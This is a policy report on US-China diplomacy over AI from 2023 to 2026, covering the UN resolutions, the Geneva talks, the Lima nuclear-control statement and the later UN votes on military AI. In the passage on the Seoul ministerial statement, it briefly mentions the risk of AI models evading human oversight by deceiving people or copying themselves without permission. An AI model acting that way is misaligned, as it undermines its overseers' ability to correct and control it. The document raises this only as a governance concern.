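The strongest wording in either resolution is the American text's call on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are "impossible to operate" in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. Nine civil society groups, including Access Now and Privacy International, commended this passage in Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*. China backed the passage, but the drafters did not name any banned use or say who judges whether a risk is undue. A government accused of using AI for mass surveillance could therefore reply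 that its system is lawful and its risks acceptable.

The Chinese text also refers to human rights several times. But it leaves out privacy, which the American text mentions repeatedly, and it puts the UN Charter ahead of human rights when calling for respect for international law. The order removes no right, but it matters to Chinese diplomats because Beijing often cites the Charter to defend state sovereignty.

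#### The dispute over a "non-discriminatory" environment

On the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, Fu used it to criticize the United States. The US Treasury had proposed a rule on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. ABC News reports that Fu called the measures "sanctions", asked Washington to lift them, and said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

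The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The American resolution had already used all four adjectives in a paragraph about the private sector and competition. American diplomats could read them there as a call for fair markets, while Fu treated them as an argument against restrictions on China. The United States accepted the wording again when it co-sponsored the Chinese resolution, but it did not agree to remove any restrictions.

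In another passage of the Chinese text, the Assembly notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder AI development and global cooperation. Chinese officials could apply that to American export controls, and American officials could answer that the controls are lawful. Neither resolution mentions export controls or sanctions.

#### The role of the UN

Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the resolution does not go that far. It uses the phrase "central and coordinating role" only for the UN's work in international development cooperation, and describes the UN as having an "important role" in AI capacity-building. The United States could therefore co-sponsor a text about aid without accepting that the UN should write the rules for AI.

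The American text is more favorable to the UN in one respect, since it recognizes the organization's unique contribution to consensus on trustworthy AI. But it adds the qualifier "consistent with its mandate", which a government can use to argue that the UN has gone too far, as the American delegate did over the scientific panel in February 2026.

### How the drafting made consensus possible

Both resolutions exclude military AI. The American resolution limits its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems to those "in the non-military domain". The Chinese resolution states that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Governments could therefore support either one without accepting any limit on AI in weapons, targeting or nuclear command.

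The exclusion of military AI was probably a condition of consensus, though public accounts of the talks do not confirm it. Each government was addressing military AI in other forums. The United States was collecting endorsements for its own non-binding declaration, which had 54 backers when *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy (2024)*, a note for the American Society of International Law, was published. China was taking part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and Fu said it broadly supported plans for a separate Assembly resolution on military AI. Consensus was harder to reach on that subject. The United States voted against such a resolution in 2025, and the Arms Control Association reports that it also opposed one on AI in nuclear command systems.

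The civil society groups objected to the military exclusion, arguing that a demand for safe and trustworthy AI should apply to armies at least as much as to civilians, and that blanket military exemptions are inconsistent with international law. They also pointed out that the Assembly had set no standard for dual-use (civilian and military) systems. For example, an army and a hospital might run the same language model, and it is unclear whether the resolution covers the developer's safety testing of that model. This gap is serious for AI because the most capable models are general-purpose.

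On other contested subjects, the resolutions include both one side's demand and the other's reservation. The Chinese text combines equal opportunities in AI with respect for intellectual property. It notes the benefits and risks of open-source software and open models, which Chinese officials had promoted at Bletchley. It also mentions "other methods and business models" alongside them. Both texts support transferring technology to poorer countries, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government can refuse to share technology it owns.

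Both resolutions also left each state free to regulate AI as it likes. The American text encourages members to act "where appropriate", in line with national priorities and through "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". The Chinese text ties its advice on national AI plans to "national circumstances and priorities". China could therefore keep its censorship rules for generative AI, and the United States could continue without a comprehensive federal AI law.

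Neither resolution creates a legal duty. According to the American Society of International Law's note, the American text sets goals and principles but does not start work on a binding agreement or propose any international governance. That text also guarantees no funding for poorer countries. The civil society groups complained that the Assembly called for "stronger partnerships" when closing the divide urgently required firmer commitments, including on funding.

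### How each government presented the result

American officials stressed rights and risk. Sullivan called the text a "baseline set of principles" and said protecting human rights was central to it. Some of his colleagues described graver risks than those in the text. The American delegate spoke of AI's "existential challenges" when introducing the draft, according to the United Nations' account. In a statement quoted in the law society's note, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must deal with risks ranging from bias to "catastrophic risks to all of humanity". China had endorsed a warning about catastrophe at Bletchley, but co-sponsoring this resolution did not amount to endorsing another.

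Chinese officials and state media stressed development. Fu told the Assembly that people in most countries had not yet been able to "truly access, use and benefit from AI". Xinhua reported that the resolution "fully embodies" the core principles of President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, although the text does not mention it. Chinese media also claimed some credit for the American resolution. In Global Times' *Cooperation among major countries important to AI devt* (2024), analysts praised China's signature as evidence of its responsible attitude and commitment to multilateralism.

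Bloomberg called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and part of a "tug of war" over AI. ABC News saw both rivalry and cooperation in the adoption of the two resolutions, which fits the record better. The governments competed for leadership by writing separate resolutions, but they also negotiated over each other's drafts and helped them pass.

China followed up on its own resolution by co-hosting a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building with Zambia, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*.

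### The Global Digital Compact

Both resolutions referred to the planned Global Digital Compact, a UN framework covering internet access, data and AI. World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Russia proposed a late amendment against interference in states' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted not to consider it and then adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus. Neither the United States nor China broke that consensus, which is weaker evidence of agreement than their co-sponsorship of the two resolutions.

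In the section on AI, governments call for risk-based governance in which all countries are fully and equally represented. They promise to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems, and to help developing countries build capacity. Like the two resolutions, the section does not define an unacceptable risk or specify which decisions a person must make.

The compact goes further than the resolutions by committing governments to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, both within the UN. This suited China, which has long preferred the UN, and the Biden administration also accepted it. The panel's task is to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact, according to the United Nations. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that two of the panel's experts are Chinese. The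 Trump administration later opposed the panel.

American support for the rest of the 2024 wording has weakened too. Both resolutions present AI as a means of achieving the UN's development goals and call for gender equality. In 2025 the United States objected to references to those goals and to gender in other UN texts. The two resolutions still stand, but the United States might not co-sponsor the same text today.

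### The four tests applied

| Text | Same words? | Specific act? | Body, channel or date? | Visible compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American resolution, March 2024 | Yes | Partly: stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | No | No |
| Chinese resolution, July 2024 | Yes | Not for governments | Yes: a UN report | Only for the report |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Yes | Yes: set up two UN bodies | Yes: the panel and the dialogue | Yes for the bodies, hardly for national policy |

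The resolutions do well on the first test because the two governments negotiated each text and then added their names to it. The test is limited, though, because two governments can confirm the same words and disagree about what they mean, as Fu's remarks about American investment rules show.

The American text comes close to passing the second test with its call to stop using certain AI systems. A government that admitted to using such a system would have to change its behavior, but it is free to decide that it has none. The one clear task in the Chinese text falls to the UN secretary-general, who was to report at the session beginning in September 2025 on the challenges poorer countries face in building AI capacity. Neither resolution sets up a line of communication between Washington and Beijing.

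Outsiders can check whether the secretary-general delivered the report and whether the panel and dialogue exist. But neither resolution requires states to report on their own testing, safeguards or aid, so it is difficult to check what the two governments have done at home.

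## The first bilateral talks and the statement on nuclear weapons, 2023 to 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one-sentence statement was the first of its kind by the two governments.

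### The agreement to talk

Both governments announced AI talks after Woodside, but only the Americans said what the talks were for. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks among several areas of cooperation and does not mention any risk from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and also found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

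Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed reporters on the results the same day. *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI talks under global governance, next to climate change, rather than under military and security affairs. Beijing was presenting AI as a subject for cooperation, not as a danger the two militaries posed to each other. Xi also complained at Woodside about American export controls, investment screening and sanctions, and his officials raised the restrictions again in Geneva.

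Some journalists had expected much more from the meeting. Citing two unnamed sources, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote in the South China Morning Post report *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the presidents were about to ban AI in weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) describes experts' surprise at the word "ban", since neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit. An American diplomat had said before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

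No pledge followed. Biden told reporters only that the two countries would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues". A year later a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, whether China had changed its position on nuclear weapons and AI. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", according to the White House transcript, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not say whether the two sides had tried to reach one there.

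Sullivan thought the Chinese leaders were sincere but in no hurry. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he recalls that Xi and Wang authorized the talks and seemed to understand in private that the technology required some cooperation, but he believes their urgency was "considerably lower than ours".

### Seven hours in Geneva

The delegations met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to a translation of the Chinese readout by Geopolitechs, a newsletter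 on technology policy. Yang brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

American officials had publicly played down expectations. One told reporters that the talks would focus on exchanging views about the technical risks of AI rather than on "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). In Reuters' *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a second official says that the two governments were competing to shape the rules on AI, though Washington hoped to explore whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries".

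Each government published its own summary the next day. The two overlap very little, though both describe a constructive exchange of views on the risks of AI. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans stressed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the phrase from their UN resolution two months earlier. They also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and affirmed the need for open lines of communication. Watson gave no examples of misuse, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses.

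The Chinese delegation argued that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The Chinese summary of the talks does not mention misuse of AI, and the American summary does not mention the UN or the restrictions. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, an Associated Press report, says the summaries "hinted at the tension" between the two governments.

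The meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) had expected. It is unclear how much the delegates said about nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reports that both sides stressed a wish to prevent a "computer-triggered nuclear war", but neither summary mentions the subject. The day before the talks, an American spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command would be a priority, according to Liang and Kuramitsu's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (2024).

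### Why the talks stalled

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

Sullivan gave the newspaper two reasons. First, Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Second, Chinese leaders were less "AGI-pilled" than American ones, meaning less convinced that developers would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task that a person can, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that Chinese officials were as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as they claimed. He argues that China is behind because its laboratories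 lack computing power, not because it chose a different goal.

The newspaper's named witnesses are American, and the Chinese participants may remember the day differently. Raising export controls at a meeting about AI made sense from Beijing's point of view, because the controls affected Chinese developers every day, while a model escaping human control was still hypothetical.

Other analysts blame the choice of delegates. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. He adds that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal, which would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander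 (2026) also describe a mismatch between technical and political officials.

The attendance lists support this explanation only in part. Several of the Chinese agencies that attended work on technology, and the two Americans in charge came from the National Security Council and the State Department. But Geopolitechs points out that China put its department for relations with the United States in charge, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. The newsletter infers that Beijing wanted to use the talks partly to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier used climate talks.

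### What the presidents affirmed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Lima. Sullivan told reporters that they had taken "an important step forward" on AI safety. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with two accounts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry posted its main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and about three and a half hours later a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

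| Subject | White House | Main Chinese readout | Later Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same words, except "stressed" for "affirmed" | The same words as the White House |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Consider the risks seriously and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
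| AI risk in general | "address the risks of AI systems" and improve AI safety | Not mentioned | "deal with risks of AI systems" and make AI safer |
| Cooperation | Improve international cooperation and promote "AI for good for all" | Much the same | Much the same |

The nuclear sentence is the firmest part of the agreement. Each government published it within hours, and the English versions match almost word for word. China confirmed the other points less prominently. Its main readout omits Xi's discussion of military AI and the risks of AI.

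The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but it appears in the readouts among sentences about AI, which shows what the presidents had in mind. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes the link explicit by referring to human control "instead of AI". Taken literally, the official wording is broader, because it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger without AI.

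Journalists sometimes reported a broader promise than the presidents had made. The Los Angeles Times wrote that both sides agreed to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons". The presidents referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, while command and control also includes the sensors, computers, communications and procedures that leaders rely on to direct nuclear forces.

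### Where the wording came from

The nuclear sentence shortens an earlier American commitment. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon made a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that year, covering presidential decisions to start or stop using the weapons.

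The United States then tried to persuade other countries to adopt the idea. It included the three-country wording in the first version of its declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it before November. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official responsible for arms control, explained that the subject needed more discussion and that the passage might have become a "stumbling block" for other governments. Liang and Kuramitsu report that in May 2024 American officials were still urging China and Russia to match the commitment.

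The commitment was a policy, so a later president could change it. The Washington Times (2023) reported that members of Congress from both parties supported a bill that would legally require a human in nuclear launch decisions. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that turned the policy into an explicit prohibition, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

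The sentence on military AI, by contrast, resembles China's own documents. In a December 2021 position paper, China asked states, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and to keep weapons under human control. It repeated the call for prudence in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged. But China uses the word itself, so it may object more to American definitions of responsibility than to the term.

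Chinese officials have also defined autonomous weapons very narrowly, as systems that have no human oversight and nobody can switch off. China can support a ban on such weapons without giving up most of the autonomous systems an army would want. Its general statements about human control therefore do not show how much control it would accept over a particular weapon.

China was far more reluctant to discuss nuclear arms. Officials from the two countries met in November 2023, and the United States proposed notifications of missile launches, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid incidents in space. Jenkins told the Senate that by May 2024 China had given no "substantive response" and had declined another meeting. The Pentagon estimated at the time that China had 500 operational warheads and would have 1,000 by 2030. Beijing has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their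 much larger arsenals first. It also promises never to use nuclear weapons first and has asked other nuclear powers to do the same.

Two months before Lima, China did not sign a text from a summit in Seoul in which about 60 countries promised human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear use, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Sullivan would not say what changed. The narrower wording in Lima probably helped, since it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not every action connected with it. Beijing may also have preferred a statement between two presidents to one drafted by a group of mostly American partners. Experts from both countries had done some of the preparatory work in unofficial talks, including a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, described in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China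 dialogue*.

### How a government decides to use nuclear weapons

The American procedure is the better known of the two. If another country fired missiles at the United States, the response would go through five stages:

1. **Early warning.** Satellites detect the heat of the launches, and radars later track the missiles. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to cross between China and the United States.
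2. **Assessment.** Officers compare the data and judge whether the attack is real.
3. **Advice.** Military commanders describe the attack to the president and explain the options for a response.
4. **Order.** The president alone decides. If the answer is yes, the president proves his or her identity with a code and the Pentagon sends an encrypted order to the forces.
5. **Launch.** Crews check that the order is authentic and fire the weapons.

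A president who wanted to respond before an enemy's missiles landed might have less than ten minutes to decide. A president considering a first strike would face no incoming missiles, but advisers would still have to assess intelligence and present options.

China publishes much less about its procedure. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls the country's nuclear weapons. For decades China planned to retaliate only after a nuclear attack had hit it, which would give its leaders more time to decide. The Pentagon believes China is now building the ability to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. Chinese leaders would then face much the same pressure as an American president.

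People have sometimes stopped a false alarm at the second stage. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would be much larger and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

### What the sentence leaves open

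The presidents clearly ruled out only letting a machine decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. They were silent or ambiguous about the other stages, most of which the 2022 Western commitment at least touches on.

| Stage | What an AI system might do | Lima sentence | Commitment of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Detect missile launches in satellite data | Silent | Human involvement in critical actions |
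| Assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real | Silent | Human involvement in critical actions |
| Advice | Rank the options and predict the enemy's reaction | Silent | Human involvement in critical actions |
| Order | Decide to use the weapons | Human control | Human control |
| Launch | Transmit the order or fire the weapons | Unclear | Human involvement in critical actions |

Suppose a warning program reports a 96% chance of an attack, and a second program recommends one of four responses. A leader with six minutes to decide approves the recommendation. A human has made the decision, so the government has kept to the Lima sentence. But software has supplied nearly everything the leader knows, and nobody has had time to check it. If a program had replaced Petrov in 1983 and passed on the alarm, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision, but based on a false report.

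Delegated launch is harder to classify. A leader could authorize a general to fire if the capital is destroyed, which would keep the decision in human hands. But a leader might instead set up a computer to fire if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the government. One government could argue that the leader made the decision when switching the system on, and another that the decision comes later, when the computer detects that the conditions for firing are met. The Lima sentence does not settle which is right. The Soviet Union built a computerized launch system roughly like this, known as Perimeter, although most accounts say that officers in a bunker had to take the last step.

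The presidents also left out ways AI could cause a nuclear crisis without being part of nuclear command. For instance, an autonomous drone might sink a submarine by mistake, or an AI-assisted cyberattack might blind a warning satellite. Humans would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but in a crisis that software had started. The sentence about prudence in military AI is relevant but too general to rule anything out. The two governments returned to military AI in 2026.

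There are good reasons not to ban AI from every stage. Software that compares several sensors could catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss, and more accurate warning gives leaders less reason to fire in haste. The 2022 commitment allows such uses, since it requires human involvement in critical actions but does not forbid help from machines. However, it does not list the critical actions, so it is less precise than it looks. Washington still opposed the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command despite the commitment.

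### A first step or a promise that cost nothing

Sullivan presented the Lima sentence as a beginning, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that a straightforward principle could become the foundation for more work on nuclear risk and AI safety. He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He later called the statement "a breaking of the seal" in his interview with the Los Angeles Times.

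The history of the talks supports him to some extent. China had turned down further arms control meetings and had just stayed out of the Seoul text, so accepting any sentence about nuclear weapons was a change. VOV's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* describes the statement as a first-of-its-kind step on two subjects where progress had been elusive. The principle was also harder to agree on than it sounds. The United States had removed similar (though broader) wording from its own declaration because other governments were not ready for it, although Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, had called the principle "the lowest-hanging fruit" in Breaking Defense and said that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree.

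Skeptics argue that the statement reflected what each government had already decided. Sullivan himself saw no "imminent risk" that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. American policy already went further than the statement, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a machine decide. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, "not the adherence to the policy". In their view, each government kept humans in control for its own reasons and would have done so whatever the other did. They think parallel statements of this kind are a realistic model for future talks, so they do not mean this as a criticism.

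The skeptics are probably right about 2024, since nothing suggests that either military changed a plan because of the Lima statement. But a promise can be useful if governments make it before they are tempted to break it. As missiles become faster and warning times shorter, commanders may begin to argue that only a machine can respond in time. A leader who accepted that argument would have to abandon a public statement made at the highest level or keep the change secret. This is a modest obstacle, and it would hardly stop a leader who feared losing a nuclear war.

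The statement also depended on people who were about to leave office. Sullivan said he had received no assurances that Donald Trump would carry out the understanding. He urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue on AI, but "they didn't seem particularly interested in it". According to Geopolitechs, negotiations between the two governments then centered on chip exports and computing power.

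### Woodside, Geneva and Lima under the four tests

| Agreement | Same words? | Specific act? | Body, channel or date? | Visible compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Only on holding talks | Yes: hold talks | Yes: talks, but no date | Yes: the talks took place |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Only in general terms | No | No | No commitment to check |
| Lima, nuclear weapons | Yes | No new act | No | No |
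| Lima, military AI | Nearly, in the later Chinese overview | No | No | No |

The Woodside understanding does well on the last three tests, even though the governments disagreed about what the talks were for. They promised to meet and did so six months later in Geneva. Their summaries of that meeting added no new commitment, although both governments expressed support for further communication.

The Lima sentence passes the first test more clearly than anything else the two governments had said to each other about AI. It fails the second because the verb "maintain" implies that humans were already in control, so neither government had to change any orders, computer systems or military doctrine. The presidents did not plan a meeting of nuclear commanders or ask officials to agree on what "control" means.

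Compliance is almost impossible to check from outside. An inspector would need to see the software in each country's warning and command systems, and any standing orders to launch after the leaders' deaths. These are among both governments' most closely guarded secrets, since an enemy who knew them could plan an attack around them. Even a full inspection's findings would no longer be reliable after the next software update.

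## Texts that one or both refused, 2024 to 2026

Besides the texts already described, the United States and China had to decide whether to accept at least thirteen prominent international texts about AI between late 2023 and February 2026. Both accepted only three: a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, a UN resolution creating two new bodies in 2025, and the declaration of the New Delhi summit in 2026. The refusals came from China in 2023 and 2024, and usually from the United States after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

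### Texts that China declined in 2023 and 2024

The UN General Assembly votes on disarmament texts twice, first in its First Committee and weeks later in plenary. The totals differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the votes. In late 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted in favor and China abstained.

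The United States and China voted the same way on the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, counts 152 yes votes in the 2023 plenary and 166 in the 2024 plenary.

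China, which abstained, was willing to discuss autonomous weapons, but its diplomats had long preferred to do so in the expert group in Geneva, where any single member can block a decision, unlike in the General Assembly. Russia, which voted against the 2023 text, openly objected to the choice of forum. It said the sponsors were trying to undermine the work done under the Geneva treaty, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

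The second AI summit was held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the United States, nine other countries and the European Union issued a leaders' declaration at an online session that China did not attend. On the second day, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a ministerial statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement.

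The ministers described the capabilities of a dangerous model in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had. They named two kinds of severe risk, which were that a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe. No earlier summit text had covered loss of control in as much detail, but China did not sign the statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 others in making separate voluntary safety commitments.

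In September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting, China declined to endorse the "Blueprint for Action" on military AI from the second REAIM summit in Seoul. The United States endorsed it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons probably made it harder for China to accept than the 2023 REAIM call to action.

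China did support a text on military AI at the UN that autumn. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, proposed a General Assembly resolution that encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI. The risks included an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States and China both voted in favor.

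### The American refusal in Paris

The third summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which listeners took as a reference to China. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

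The Paris statement warned less strongly about AI's dangers than the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It dealt mainly with access to AI, the labor market, energy use and international cooperation. The United States refused it under a new administration that objected to regulation and international governance and was also removing references to diversity and climate from American policy in general. Fear of admitting that AI is dangerous cannot explain the refusal, because the United States had endorsed the stronger warnings in the two earlier texts.

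### The panel that Washington first let through

When the Assembly created the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, the United States did not ask for a vote. Neither can make rules that bind states. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy.

The United States chose to stay silent on the AI text. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its delegates were therefore willing to stand alone. They may have judged the AI text harmless, or thought that opposing it was not worth a defeat.

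### Autonomous weapons and military AI in late 2025

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee voted on both subjects again. This time the United States opposed both texts.

The resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The official UN roll call shows that the United States voted against it, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia, and that China abstained. The sponsors had made the text more demanding than before. It called on the Geneva group to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

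Delegates also voted separately on eleven of the paragraphs. The United States supported seven and opposed four, while China abstained on all eleven, including five that nobody opposed. The United States thus agreed with more of the text than China did, even though its final vote was more hostile. China's abstentions suggest that it was reserving its position on the whole exercise, whereas the American objections concerned particular passages.

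The Netherlands and South Korea had also brought back their resolution on military AI. The committee approved it by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The American delegate explained the vote at some length, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The delegate made four points:

- The United States would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".
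- The resolution risked leading to a global governance regime with central control over the technology and over American forces.
- International human rights law was not relevant to the subject.
- The United States welcomed discussion of military AI with other countries, but outside the UN.

The text's main addition was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, open to all states, companies and researchers. UN staff would write a factual summary afterwards. The secretariat estimated the cost at less than $80,000. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors were not assuming a fixed endpoint and wanted states to define one together.

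The United States worried about where the process might lead, though a three-day meeting is itself far from central control of anyone's armed forces. The history of talks on autonomous weapons gives that worry some support. They also began with informal meetings in Geneva, in 2014, and eleven years later the experts were drafting the elements of an instrument. But such processes move slowly, as these talks did, and in Geneva the United States could block any result it disliked.

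India and Russia, like the United States, objected to the reference to human rights law. India voted for the resolution but abstained on the two paragraphs concerned, saying that humanitarian law governs armed conflict. Russia called the reference counterproductive. Mexico, by contrast, complained that some states had resisted clear references to human control.

The plenary confirmed the result on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted against. The United Nations lists China as neither opposing nor abstaining, and China voted on nuclear command the same day, so it was almost certainly present and in favor.

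### Nuclear command and the Lima statement

Also on 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States voted against it and China abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, also lists Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

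The resolution covers far more than the Lima statement of a year earlier. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the whole command, control and communications system, including any parts that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

| | Lima statement, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The command, control and communications systems |
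| Does it cover early warning and advice? | Silent | Yes, as far as they are part of those systems |
| Does it mention AI? | Not in the sentence itself | Yes |
| Link to disarmament | None | Applies until the total elimination of nuclear weapons |

Suppose software on a warning satellite automatically discards thousands of false signals a minute. The Lima statement does not apply to this software. The resolution would require a person to control and oversee the system, which could mean approving each discarded signal or only being able to switch the software off. A government could therefore keep its Lima promise and still have practical reasons to reject the resolution.

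The preamble may have been another obstacle. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. A nuclear-armed government may see such a text as an attempt to restrict its forces in the name of AI safety.

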